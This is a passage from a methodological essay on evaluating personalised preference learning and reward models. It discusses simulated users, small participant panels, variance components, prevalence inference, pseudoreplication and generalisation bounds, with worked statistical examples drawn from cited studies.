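How well these results predict a real user's gain depends on what the profiles contain. On one set of tasks, assistants without memory violated 98.8% to 100% of the applicable preferences. The profiles evidently describe people who want almost the opposite of what the assistant does by default, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Zhou and colleagues ran a separate test with 29 checks drawn from real users' corrections. Assistants without rules satisfied 31.6% of these, even though the researchers had selected cases in which an assistant had done something the user didn't want. Users who are happy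 with most of the default behaviour would have less to gain.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants' memory with more detailed simulated users. The users are four characters from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, and the researchers used the scripts to work out how each would like to be helped. Each user has 14 preferences, such as how much explanation they want and whether the assistant may act without asking, set separately for work and personal life, which makes 28 settings per user. Where the scripts contained no usable evidence, the researchers chose the settings themselves.

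Each simulated user then spends 99 sessions with the assistant, spread over four fictional months. It reveals its preferences only by reacting to what the assistant does. It also remembers earlier sessions, so it may become more insistent if the assistant repeats a mistake. Five scripted events each change one of the user's preferences. Assistants with memory systems that retrieved relevant records did no better than assistants with no memory. An assistant with a system that kept notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong.

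Li and colleagues checked that the simulated users stayed in character. Two annotators read a sample of sessions and agreed that the reactions conveyed the intended preference in 99.3% of cases. This shows that the language model follows its profile, but not whether any real person has those preferences. Writers also make sitcom characters more distinctive than most people.

The researchers also changed names and places so that the assistants couldn't recognise the characters. A language model guessed 53.2% of the settings correctly when it knew the source characters, but 46.4% from the anonymised profile, barely above the chance level of 45.2%. This suggests that it is hard to predict how someone wants to be helped from a description of their personality. A simulated user given only such a description would have to make up most of the preferences. Errors in the settings could also have lowered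 the accuracy, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### A standard deviation over three profiles

Zhou and colleagues report the 34.7% violation rate with a standard deviation of 7.5 points "over three simulated users". This standard deviation does not measure run-to-run variance or the variation to expect among real users.

The results for different profiles vary because the profiles differ and because each run involves chance. If the researchers average R runs for each profile, then

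variance across profiles = variance due to the profiles + (run-to-run variance / R).

With one run per profile, differences between profiles cannot be distinguished from chance variation between runs. Suppose that three profiles have violation rates of 28%, 34% and 42%, a standard deviation of about 7 points. If two more runs of the first profile gave 27% and 29%, chance would explain little of the spread, and the profiles would really differ. If they gave 20% and 36%, chance alone could account for the spread.

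Repeating each profile would solve this problem but still wouldn't show how much real users vary, because the spread depends on which profiles the researchers choose. Three users who all want brief answers and tidy files would give a small standard deviation, while a user who hates being interrupted and one who wants to approve every step would probably give a larger one. Neither standard deviation measures how common such people are.

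Even if the three profiles were a random sample of users and their results followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation across users could be anywhere from about 4 to 47 points, by the same calculation as for three runs. More test tasks per user don't make up for having so few users. The memory test of Li and colleagues has 33 final and mid-course checks per user, or 132 for each combination of memory system and language model, but all of them involve the same four characters. The six comparisons in *TellOnce* also share one small set of profiles, so winning all six is much weaker evidence about users than it would be if each comparison used new users.

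A few deliberately different profiles can still be a good stress test. A memory system might work for a user who wants constant updates and fail for one who wants none, and an average would hide that difference. Reporting the result for each profile would be more useful here than reporting a standard deviation.

### Checking a simulated user against the person

Researchers can test whether a language model can stand in for a particular person by building a profile from some of the person's answers and comparing the model's choices with the person's on new pairs. How often the two agree can be misleading, even though it is the obvious measure.

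Suppose Anna picks her favourite of two outputs 80% of the time. A program that copies her perfectly, including her inconsistency, will match her choices only 68% of the time, as often as she would match her own if asked again. A program that always picks her favourite will match them 80% of the time. The second program predicts her choices better but behaves less like her, and a system trained on its more consistent answers may do better than one Anna trains herself. Researchers should therefore also compare a program's consistency with the user's, by asking both some questions twice.

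High agreement may also reflect tastes that nearly everyone shares. To test for this, researchers can compare Anna's answers with those of a program that simulates someone else. If Anna's program matches her answers 70% of the time and Ben's matches them 69% of the time, the programs have captured what most people like and almost nothing about Anna in particular. Such programs might be adequate for testing a population model, but they would make users look far more alike than they are, so a method that adapts to individuals would seem to help little.

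This test requires real answers from each person. If the programs pass, researchers have some reason to use them in place of those people for further, similar questions. The programs still provide no information about anyone whose answers the researchers never collected.

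## Studies with a handful of people

Learning about other users requires collecting answers from some of them. A research group can often recruit three to thirty people. What such a panel shows about everyone else depends on what each person did, how the researchers found them, and whether they count people or answers in the analysis.

### Ten experts and two tools

Comparing clips two at a time is slow. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an interface that sorts clips into a tree of similar movements. The trainer picks two groups and says which is better. The software then draws as many pairs of clips as the larger group has members and records the same preference for each pair.

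Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work tried both this tool and the ordinary one. They had 2.5 years of experience on average, and eight already knew RLHF. Each person trained the one-legged Hopper for 21 minutes with each tool, and the researchers balanced the order. They told everyone that the robot's centre should move to the right and that its height should break ties, so participants could differ in speed and skill but not in their goal.

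With the new tool, participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these contradicted the true score, compared with 12.8% with the ordinary tool. Their robots scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 with the ordinary tool. Kompatscher and colleagues claim that the new tool is more efficient but say that the sample is too small to claim a significant improvement in the robots. Seven of the ten participants got a better robot with the new tool, but this supports their caution, because seven or more would do so 17% of the time if the tools were equally good.

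Nine of the ten people gave more preferences with the new tool, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But the count overstates the tool's advantage, because a single decision about two groups of eight clips counts as eight preferences.

Each person trained only one robot with each tool, as in the RIME study, so luck may explain any one person's result. One participant trained the study's best robot with the new tool and the second-best of those trained with the ordinary one. This person may have been an unusually good trainer, but two runs are too few to establish that.

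The paper's abstract reports a larger figure, a 69.34% improvement in the trained robots. This figure comes from simulated users on six tasks, with five runs per task and method. The simulated user of the new tool used the clips' true scores, which no real trainer can see, to choose which groups to compare.

### One person's history against everyone's

If people differ in stable ways, a person's past answers should predict their future ones better than other people's answers do. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that builds small apps on request, such as a study planner. The system adds marks to each app to ask the user about a design decision or offer alternatives. This is closer to customising software than to training a reward model, but the question about users is the same.

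In Kim and colleagues' first study, 12 people from an online community at the researchers' institution each completed three sessions: a learning task, a planning task and a writing task. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in each measure was associated with the person and how much with the type of task. They conclude that responses varied more across people than across tasks, although they acknowledge that none of the tests was significant.

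The comparison is uneven because sorting 36 sessions into 12 groups accounts for more variation by chance than sorting them into three. If neither people nor tasks made any difference, the expected shares of variation would be 11/35 for the 12 groups and 2/35 for the three.

| Measure | Share that goes with the person | Share that goes with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance alone | 31% | 6% |
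| How welcome the questions felt | 43% | 4% |
| How often people acted on marks | 48% | 3% |
| Satisfaction with the app | 47% | 5% |
| Typing or clicking to respond | 35% | 15% |

The shares for people are 4 to 17 points above chance. That is some evidence that people differ, but much less than comparing 48% with 3% suggests.

Three of the 12 then used the system on their own tasks for three or four days, in six or seven sessions each. They were two master's students and an undergraduate, aged 23 to 29. The researchers used each person's first three sessions to forecast whether that person would act on each mark in later sessions. The researchers also made a second forecast from the participants' pooled history.

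They compared the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person acted and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Participant | Forecast from own history | Forecast from pooled history |
|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| P8 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| P3 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

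Forecasts from a person's own history were slightly better for two people and slightly worse for the third. For P2 and P3, they did no better than predicting 50% every time. P8's lower score doesn't show that his history helped predict which marks he would act on, because always predicting 20% for someone who acts on one mark in five at random would also give a low score, 0.16.

Users' feelings were easier to predict than their actions. P2 was glad of every mark she rated in the later sessions, which matched the prediction from her own history, while the prediction from the pooled history was off by 0.90. P8's later ratings averaged −0.40, compared with predictions of −0.50 from his own history and +0.10 from the pooled history. Kim and colleagues claim that stable preferences appeared more clearly in how users felt about being asked than in what they did. The claim rests on two people's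 ratings, and from the fourth session on the system was adapting its marks to each person, which may have influenced how they felt.

### The people or the algorithm

When one group of trainers gets better results than another, the cause may be the trainers' answers or the algorithm that learns from them. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues separated the two by removing the human trainers.

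The participants were 30 people with little experience of robots, recruited through flyers and advertisements on campus and social media. Each taught a real humanoid robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Half were randomly assigned to rate every movement from one to five stars, and the other half to watch two movements and choose the better one. Each kind of feedback went to a different learning algorithm. Teaching ended after five catches in a row or 80 movements.

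Robots taught by choices made their first catch much sooner and caught the ball more often, and both differences were significant. Participants rated the two systems about equally. In a follow-up, two cameras measured how close the ball came to the cup, and each algorithm learned from those distances in 30 runs.

| Source of feedback | First catch: stars | First catch: choices | Share caught: stars | Share caught: choices |
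|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | movement 36 | movement 19 | 18% | 30% |
| Cameras | movement 24 | movement 28 | 25% | 19% |

With the cameras, the choice algorithm lost its early lead, and the star algorithm caught significantly more balls. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the original difference came from the people, who were much better at choosing than at rating. The published averages and spreads support this conclusion, since the gap between the algorithms' shares of catches changed by 18 percentage points from one experiment to the other, with a standard error of about 6.

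Attributing the swing to the people still leaves more than one possible explanation. The cameras gave the star algorithm an exact distance, while a person could give only five levels of approval, so part of the swing may come from the coarse scale. Many people also became stricter after the first catch (six according to the paper's table of interviews, ten according to its text), so the same movement could earn five stars early on and three later. None of the 14 choosers who answered the question about strategy said they had changed theirs.

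Each person taught the robot only once, but the camera runs, like runs with a simulated user, give a rough idea of how much of the spread was luck. Among choosers, the standard deviation of the share caught was 17 points, compared with 12 for the same algorithm with cameras. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 12 points for differences between people and their inconsistency. But the timing of the first catch varied slightly more in the camera runs than among people, so the same subtraction leaves no spread to attribute to people. With 15 people per group, both estimates are uncertain.

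### When every user succeeds

Suppose a method works for everyone on a small panel. Let θ be the share of the population for whom it works. If the researchers draw n users at random, the chance that it works for all of them is θⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the share at which this chance is exactly 5%:

θⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 0.05^(1/n).

If the true share were any lower, a panel with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

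| Users, all successful | Lower bound on the population's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

The best possible result for a panel the size of RIME's is five successes out of five, and even that is compatible with a method that fails for more than four people in ten. The lower bound for a single user is 5% here, rather than the 2.5% given earlier for a single run, because the earlier interval was two-sided and reserved half of its 5% for errors in the other direction.

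The calculation assumes that the users are a random sample of the population and that the verdict on each one is correct. Small panels usually violate both assumptions.

### Colleagues and volunteers

Colleagues are the easiest people to recruit, but they often have a researcher's knowledge of the system. People from the same laboratory may also share habits, which would make their successes less independent than they appear. Colleagues may also score a friend's robot too generously, so the ratings may be biased as well as the sample.

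Suppose a method works for 90% of people with technical training and 40% of everyone else, and that one person in ten has the training. The success rate in the population is then 45%. If the researchers test five trained colleagues, the method will work for all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the formula will then give a lower bound of 55%, which is above the population's actual rate. With a random sample of five, this mistake would occur about 2% of the time. Testing more colleagues would not correct the error, because the estimate would approach the 90% rate for trained people instead of the population's 45%.

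Recruiting strangers through advertisements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People who answer an advertisement for a robot study are probably more curious about robots than average and have time to spare, and they tend to be students. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of choosing queries about robot routes with 25 people from a university campus. They were aged 20 to 39, and 18 were men.

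Selection continues after recruitment. The three people who used the app-building system for several days had already tried it once and were willing to come back, so the group probably excluded anyone who had found its questions unbearable. Volunteers can also understate difficulty. Hindemith and colleagues suspect that their participants reported a low workload partly because they didn't want to admit that the task was demanding.

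The instructions participants received narrow the conclusions further. Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer routes on which a robot carrying coffee avoided passing over electronics and a delivery robot avoided asphalt roads. The researchers could then compare the scores the method learned with the intended scores. After six queries, the median correlation between the two was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for delivery. These correlations measure how well the method recovers a goal that someone else has assigned. The experts training Hopper and the people teaching the ball game also had assigned goals. If every participant in such a study succeeded, the lower bound would apply to the share of people who can teach an assigned goal.

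### Testing each person, then counting

Researchers usually use a test to decide whether a user shows an effect, and the test can be wrong. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, prevalence inference, that accounts for these errors. The researcher tests for the effect within each person, counts the people who show it, and estimates the share of the population who would show it in the same experiment.

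Let γ be that share, and let α be the test's false positive rate. A randomly chosen person gives a positive result either because the effect is there and the test detects it, or by mistake. The probability of a positive result is therefore

θ = γ + (1 − γ)α, which gives γ = (θ − α)/(1 − α).

This also corrects the bound for a panel with no failures. With five users and a 5% false positive rate, the lower bound falls only from 55% to 53%. If the verdict is lenient enough that half of the unsuccessful users would pass, the bound falls to 10%.

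As an example with a failure, suppose five trainers each complete a randomised series of sessions with two training methods, A and B. The researcher tests each trainer's results separately at the 5% level. The gains below are invented and are measured in clean landings out of 20 flips.

| Trainer | Average gain from method A | Significant for this person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | Yes |
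| 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No |

If method A helped nobody, four or more positive results out of five would occur about 3 times in 100,000. The best estimate of the share of people who would show the effect is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.95, or 79%. Treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible at first, then weighting each by how well it predicts four positives out of five, gives a 96% interval of about 36% to 98%. The effect is clearly real and not rare, but it may not extend to most people. If half the population would show it, a panel of five would still produce four or more positives 22% of the time.

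The usual analysis instead tests whether the average gain in the population differs from zero. Here the average is 4.8 landings, and a t-test on the five gains gives p = 0.07, which many papers would report as no significant effect. If trainer 4 had gained 5 landings instead of 12, the average would drop to 3.4, but the p-value would fall to 0.02. A very large gain increases the spread between people, which makes the estimate of the average less certain. Ince and colleagues show the same disagreement between the two approaches in a simulated brain-recording experiment with five participants. The average effect was not significant at any moment, yet the individual tests put the share of people showing an effect at 56% or more.

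The average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. In another simulation, Ince and colleagues simulated 50 people whose effects varied from person to person but averaged zero across the population. With 500 measurements each, 32 people showed a significant effect, and the estimated prevalence was 62%. The test of the average was correctly non-significant. A training method that suits half its users and frustrates the other half would produce the same pattern. Someone deciding whether to release it would need to know both the prevalence and the average effect.

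Prevalence inference needs a lot of data from each person. When simulated participants provided only 20 measurements each, 11 of the 50 reached significance, which corresponds to a prevalence of about 18%. Yet nearly everyone in that population had some effect, and the test of the average detected one (p = 0.008). A low estimate may therefore mean that the effect is rare or that the individual tests were weak. The method also can't be used with data from one person alone, and it can't be applied to robot quality in the studies of Kompatscher or Hindemith, because no participant trained more than one robot with the same tool.

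### Users as a sample

Both the lower bound and prevalence inference treat users as a sample from a population. Researchers can instead treat users as fixed conditions, just as they would treat two training methods when they want to draw conclusions only about those two. This is fine if the conclusion is only about the users studied, but a conclusion about users in general has to account for how results vary between users.

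The psychologist Herbert Clark made the classic statement of this argument, about words, in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Suppose that people read a list of twenty nouns faster than a list of twenty verbs. Researchers at the time usually allowed for chance in the selection of readers, but not in the selection of words. A significant result then showed that new readers would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that nouns in general are faster to read, because a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the difference. Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise to both people and words must treat both as samples. In preference learning, the same applies to users and the items they compare.

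Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose five users each choose 200 times between the outputs of a new system and an old one, and they pick the new system 50%, 55%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the time.

| Analysis | Sample size | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | 1,000 answers | 66% | 63% to 69% |
| Use one percentage per user | 5 users | 66% | 46% to 86% |

The pooled analysis is pseudoreplication, and its interval makes a clear majority look certain. The second analysis bases its interval on the spread of the five percentages. That interval is seven times as wide and includes the possibility that the average user prefers the old system. More answers from the same five people would narrow the first interval but barely change the second, so it matters a lot how a fixed budget is divided between users and answers.

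In the app-building study by Kim and colleagues, users acted on 67 of the 134 marks that interrupted them (50%) and 72 of the 195 quieter ones (37%). The researchers report no significance test for this difference. Treating the marks as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02. But all the responses came from just 12 people, some of whom acted on marks far more readily than others. If the most responsive people happened to see more of the interrupting marks, the gap could appear even if the type of mark made no difference. Calculating the gap for each person and then analysing those 12 gaps would rule out this explanation.

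## How precision depends on the number of users

A study limited to 300 test answers could collect them all from one person or 15 from each of 20 people. The better choice depends on how much users, training runs and individual answers vary, and on whether the researchers want conclusions about that one person or about everyone.

### Users, runs and answers

Suppose each of m users trains a system r times, then compares each trained system's output with a baseline's in n test questions. An answer counts as 1 if the user prefers the trained system's output and 0 if not. Each answer is the sum of four parts: the population average, the amount by which this user differs from it, the amount by which this training run differs from the user's usual result, and the chance variation in the answer itself.

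Averaging shrinks the last three parts, but not equally. All of one user's answers share the same user difference, so the study has only m independent draws of it, however many answers it collects. It has m × r draws of the run difference and m × r × n of the answer variation. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by their number, and the variances of independent parts add up, so

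variance of the average = V_user/m + V_run/(m r) + V_answer/(m r n).

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 between users, 0.05 between runs and 0.5 for a single answer. The 0.5 is about right for yes-or-no answers near an even split. The variances are then 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.25.

If one user completes three runs and gives 100 answers about each, the run and answer terms add up to 0.0025/3 + 0.25/300, or about 0.0017. The standard error is then 0.041 for a conclusion about this user only. A conclusion about the population must also include the user term of 0.01, which raises the standard error to 0.108. With an average of 0.65, this user's true score is probably between 0.57 and 0.73, while the population's could be between 0.44 and 0.86.

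| Users | Runs per user | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 300 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 1 | 15 | 300 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 300 | 0.037 |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 300 | 0.032 |

Collecting a hundred times as many answers from the single user barely reduces the standard error of the population estimate, which can't fall below the standard deviation between users, 0.10. Twenty users with 15 answers each give a more precise estimate for the population than the single user's 300 answers give for that user. The last two rows both require 60 training runs, but the estimate is more precise when the runs are spread across 60 people than across 20.

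The formula applies to transfer of the method, because each user trains their own system. If m judges all rated one finished system instead, the run term would stay at V_run however large m was.

### Why one user gives no estimate of V_user

The population interval for the single user, 0.44 to 0.86, relies on a between-user standard deviation that I assumed for the example. A study with one user couldn't have estimated it. The usual estimate of variance divides the sum of squared distances from the average by one less than the number of users, which for one user is zero divided by zero.

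No estimation method can recover V_user, the variance in true scores between users, from one user's answers. Suppose the user's true score is 0.65. The user could come from a population where everyone's true score is 0.65, or from one where true scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which would put this user one standard deviation above the average. The answers depend only on this user's true score and on chance, so they have the same distribution in both cases, and even a million answers would not show which population the user came from. A researcher with one user can only take V_user from another study or assume a value.

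Two users are enough to estimate the standard deviation across users, but the estimate is nearly useless because the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.45 to 32 times the observed one. With 20 users, the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times. As with small numbers of runs, these figures assume a normal distribution.

Researchers who only want the standard error for the population don't need to separate V_user from V_run. They can divide the standard deviation of the users' averages by √m, because that standard deviation already includes the noise from runs and answers. In the design with 20 users and 15 answers each, it would be about 0.17, and 0.17/√20 gives the correct standard error of 0.038.

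### A bound on the error for unknown users

A similar problem arises when researchers fit a reward model to some people's answers and want to know how well it will predict other people's. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) analyse this case mathematically in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their raters compare pairs of outputs from a fixed distribution, so the training is not interactive.

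They distinguish two goals. *Intra-user generalisation* means predicting new choices by the raters whose answers trained the model. *Inter-user generalisation* means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including held-out users, whose answers were not used to train the shared part of the model. A model that does well on the first goal can still do badly on the second.

To measure error, Barreto and colleagues use the logarithmic penalty that most reward models minimise, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let L_train be a model's average penalty on the training answers and L_pop its average penalty over the whole population. Their Proposition 1 states that, for any model fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

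|L_pop − L_train| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 g m (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

Here m is the number of raters, and n is the number of answers from each. W is the variance of the penalty within one person's answers, averaged over people, and B is the variance of people's average penalties. A smaller δ corresponds to higher confidence and increases g, which makes the bound larger. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is about 3.69.

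Some rearranging brings out the connection with the variance formula. The right-hand side equals

g/3m + √((g/3m)² + 2g(W/(m n) + B/m)),

and W/(m n) + B/m is the variance of an average over m people with n answers each, without the run term. As n grows, W/(m n) disappears but B/m and g/3m remain, so the bound levels off above zero. As m grows, everything shrinks, and the bound approaches zero at a rate of 1/√m even if each rater gives only one answer.

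For a fixed total of m × n answers, the bound is smallest with one answer per rater, because W/(m n) stays the same however the answers are divided and the other terms fall as m rises. The table shows several ways to divide 300 answers, using illustrative values of 0.04 for W and 0.01 for B.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.52 |
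| 20 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.056 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.039 |

Giving the 20 raters an unlimited number of questions would only lower their bound from 0.153 to 0.148.

### A bound above 1

The penalties lie between 0 and 1, so L_pop and L_train can never differ by more than 1. A bound of 2.49 therefore doesn't rule out any possible difference between them. Even if W and B were both zero, the bound for one rater would still be 2g/3, or about 2.46.

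An upper bound limits how large the error can be, so the true error may be small even when the bound exceeds the largest possible error. The bound therefore does not prove that a model trained on one person fails for others. With the variances in the table, the penalty measured on one rater's 300 answers would typically differ from the population's penalty by about 0.10.

Chebyshev's inequality gives a useful limit for the same case. It guarantees that an average falls within 4.5 standard errors of its true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution, which here means within 0.45. The figure of 2.49 is larger because Barreto and colleagues used an inequality designed for averages over many people. But both inequalities require a value for B, and the main obstacle for a single-user study is that one rater can't provide it.

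### A model chosen from the data

Proposition 1 covers a model that someone chose before seeing the answers. Real training picks the model that fits the answers best, and that model will usually have a lower penalty on those answers than over the whole population. Proposition 2 allows for this and compares the chosen model with the model in the same class that would have the lowest penalty over the whole population.

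The proof replaces the class, which may be infinite, with a finite list of N representatives. Each model has a representative whose penalty is always within a small distance α of its own. The bound from Proposition 1 then has to hold for all N representatives at once, so g becomes ln(2N/δ). The chosen model's penalty exceeds the best model's by at most twice the new bound plus 4α.

Because g grows only with the logarithm of the class size, the class can be large, up to a point. A million representatives raise g from 3.7 to 17.5. With the same variances as before, 20 raters with 15 answers each would then give a limit of 1.24 before adding 4α, which is again uninformative, while 100 raters with three answers each would give 0.33.

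For a real language model, N could be far larger than a million, because the paper's general formula for N has an exponent that multiplies the number of users by the number of possible questions and pairs of answers. Barreto and colleagues also derive a version for logistic regression, a simpler class, but at 95% confidence one of its terms exceeds 1 by itself when there are fewer than 22 raters. The propositions are good evidence of whether the error rises or falls as researchers add raters or answers, but they don't reliably show how many raters a project needs.

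They also assume that the raters are a random sample of the population, and that the pairs each rater sees don't depend on earlier answers. An interactive loop violates the second assumption.

### Reward features and simulated raters

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward model that adapts to each user. A shared network turns every output into a list of numbers, the *reward features*, and each person h has a list of weights. The person's score for an output is the weighted sum

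r_h = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_d f_d.

Training fits the features and the raters' weights together. For a new user, the software freezes the features and fits only that user's weights, which takes few answers because d is small.

The researchers tested it on simulated raters so that they could control how many there were and how much they disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of synonyms for words in the question. Each simulated rater either likes or dislikes each property, which makes 2¹³, or 8,192, possible raters. A rater always chooses the text with the higher total score based on these likes and dislikes. The model learned its own features from the choices, without access to the 13 properties. The texts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training comparisons.

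The researchers trained the model on 20 to 100 raters, then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 held-out users. They repeated everything five times with newly drawn raters, so the variation between runs partly reflects which people they sampled. In most studies with human trainers, the variation between repeated runs doesn't reflect this.

Accuracy on held-out users rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts, but accuracy on the raters' own new choices tended to fall, because each additional rater gives the model another set of preferences to fit. A researcher who tested only on the original raters would have concluded that adding people made the model worse.

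However, this experiment doesn't test the advice about a fixed budget. The researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters to keep the number of answers per rater about the same, so 100 raters supplied five times as many answers as 20. Each rater also gave far more than one answer, with about 3,200 training answers from each in the standard setting of 60 raters.

The researchers varied disagreement by changing the probability that a simulated person likes each property. People disagree most at 50% and become alike as the probability approaches 100%. More disagreement made an ordinary population model perform much worse, but it made almost no difference to the adaptive model if that model had at least 32 features. In a further test, where the raters came from a different distribution than the held-out users, both models performed worse, but the population model's performance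 fell much more.

The next table compares accuracy on held-out users. The adaptive methods received 10 answers from each new user, and the two neural networks were also tested with 100.

| Method | Accuracy with 10 answers | Accuracy with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Population model, no adaptation | 62.6% | |
| Population model with a new final layer per user | 62.9% | |
| Neural network with 3 layers | 55.4% | 57.1% |
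| Neural network with 5 layers | 52.4% | 56.2% |
| Reward features (32) | 70.5% | |

Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when their prompt included 10 of the user's earlier choices. The researchers suspect that the examples had no effect and that both models applied their default standard for a good answer. On a separate measure of accuracy, for the four raters whose choices were also used in training, reward features scored about the same as an earlier method, variational preference learning (61.6% and 61.5%, respectively).

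Barreto and colleagues conclude from the second row that features learned without telling raters apart can't capture how people differ. That may be right, but the new final layer had 1,024 weights per user, compared with 32 for the reward features, and 10 answers are very few for fitting 1,024 weights. The simulated people also suited the winning method because their preferences were weighted sums of a few properties, which may not be true of real preferences.

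The researchers then replaced the simulated people with existing reward models, eight for one dataset and ten for another, each trained on the preferences of real groups. They trained on all but one of these models and used 50 answers to adapt to the one left out. Reward features matched or beat the population model in most cases. The researchers kept only the comparisons on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so an adaptive method had more to gain than it would on ordinary data.

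### Reasons to ask one person many questions

Collecting one answer per rater works well for estimating an average but poorly for learning how individuals differ. In the reward-feature model, a single answer from a rater fits half of all possible weights, and there is no second answer to check them against. Barreto and colleagues explain that one answer at a time is enough in theory because the same rater will eventually be drawn again, but in a population of millions, that won't happen within any realistic budget.

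In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) find the exact minimum number of answers needed per person in an idealised case, where everyone labels items yes or no, without errors, by drawing a boundary through the same k unknown features. They prove that k + 2 answers each can be enough to learn the features, but that k + 1 answers each are not, no matter how many people take part.

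With one feature, k + 2 is three. A candidate feature orders the labelled items along a line, and some boundary on that line will fit any two labels. It therefore takes at least three answers to show that the candidate is wrong, which they can do because no single boundary produces yes, no, yes.

With the minimum of k + 2 answers per person, the number of people in their guarantee grows exponentially with k. It grows far more slowly when each person gives more answers. Adapting to a new person also takes more than k + 2 answers. In the worst case, it takes roughly k/ε² to get an error within ε of the best possible, or on the order of 1,300 answers for 13 features and an ε of 0.1. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users were much easier to adapt to, with accuracy rising from 55% after one answer to 71% after 10 and 79% after 90. The exact minimum would also change for noisy choices between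 pairs.

Repeated answers are necessary for measuring consistency, too. If a thousand strangers each compare the same two outputs once and split evenly, everyone might be undecided, or half might firmly prefer each output. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of such data can distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice can. If D_different is how often two people disagree with each other and D_same is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, then

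lasting disagreement = 2 × (D_different − D_same).

In the undecided population, both rates are 50% and lasting disagreement is 0. In the divided population, D_same is 0% and lasting disagreement is 1, its maximum. The people who compared chatbot answers twice, three days apart, changed their choice in 32% of cases. If two different people disagreed on 40% of those pairs, lasting disagreement would be 0.16, and most of the apparent difference in taste would be due to individuals' inconsistency.

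The formula requires the two answers to be independent given the person's preferences, so remembered answers make disagreement look more lasting than it is. Finding out how many people would rather not choose also requires a "no preference" option. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, where at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with a "no preference" option per question were enough to classify the disagreement reliably. Their formal guarantee would have required about 9,000 repeated pairs.

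Then there is the cost of finding people. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people label the same text differently, notes that a group reflecting the whole target population has to be large, and that collecting many labels per item can be a problem for research groups with little money. The variance formula shows how far to compromise. If each user completes one run, and recruiting and training that user costs as much as c answers, the best number of answers per user is

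n = √(c × V_answer/(V_user + V_run)).

With the variances used earlier, the fraction is 20. If adding a user takes as many resources as collecting 45 answers, each user should give 30 answers. If it takes as many as collecting 500, each should give 100. In interactive training, one volunteer may occupy the computers for days, so it makes sense to ask each person many test questions, as long as there are still enough people to estimate V_user.

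### Dividing ratings between people and items

Test items are also a sample, as Clark argued about nouns and verbs. Researchers who collect ratings of finished outputs must therefore decide how many items to use and how many people should rate each one.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this by resampling existing datasets. They created two artificial systems, one whose ratings came from the same pool as the human ones and one with 30% of its ratings scrambled, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that could show the first was better. One method drew raters separately for every item, as if no one had rated more than one, while the other took into account that the same people rate many items.

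Ignoring which ratings came from the same person, a form of pseudoreplication, made the evidence look stronger. For 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.019 when the analysis ignored who had rated what, and 0.045 when it took this into account. For a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, taking this into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

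The best way to divide ratings among people depended on what the researchers measured. When they compared the full spread of opinions about each conversation, the smallest design that gave a significant result used 1,000 ratings, with 100 people each rating the same 10 conversations. This agrees with the advice to prefer many people with few answers each, though the researchers tried no more than 100 people. When they compared only the majority verdicts, they needed 5,000 ratings, and 40 people each rating 125 conversations worked best. For majority verdicts on the social media comments, one rating per comment was best.

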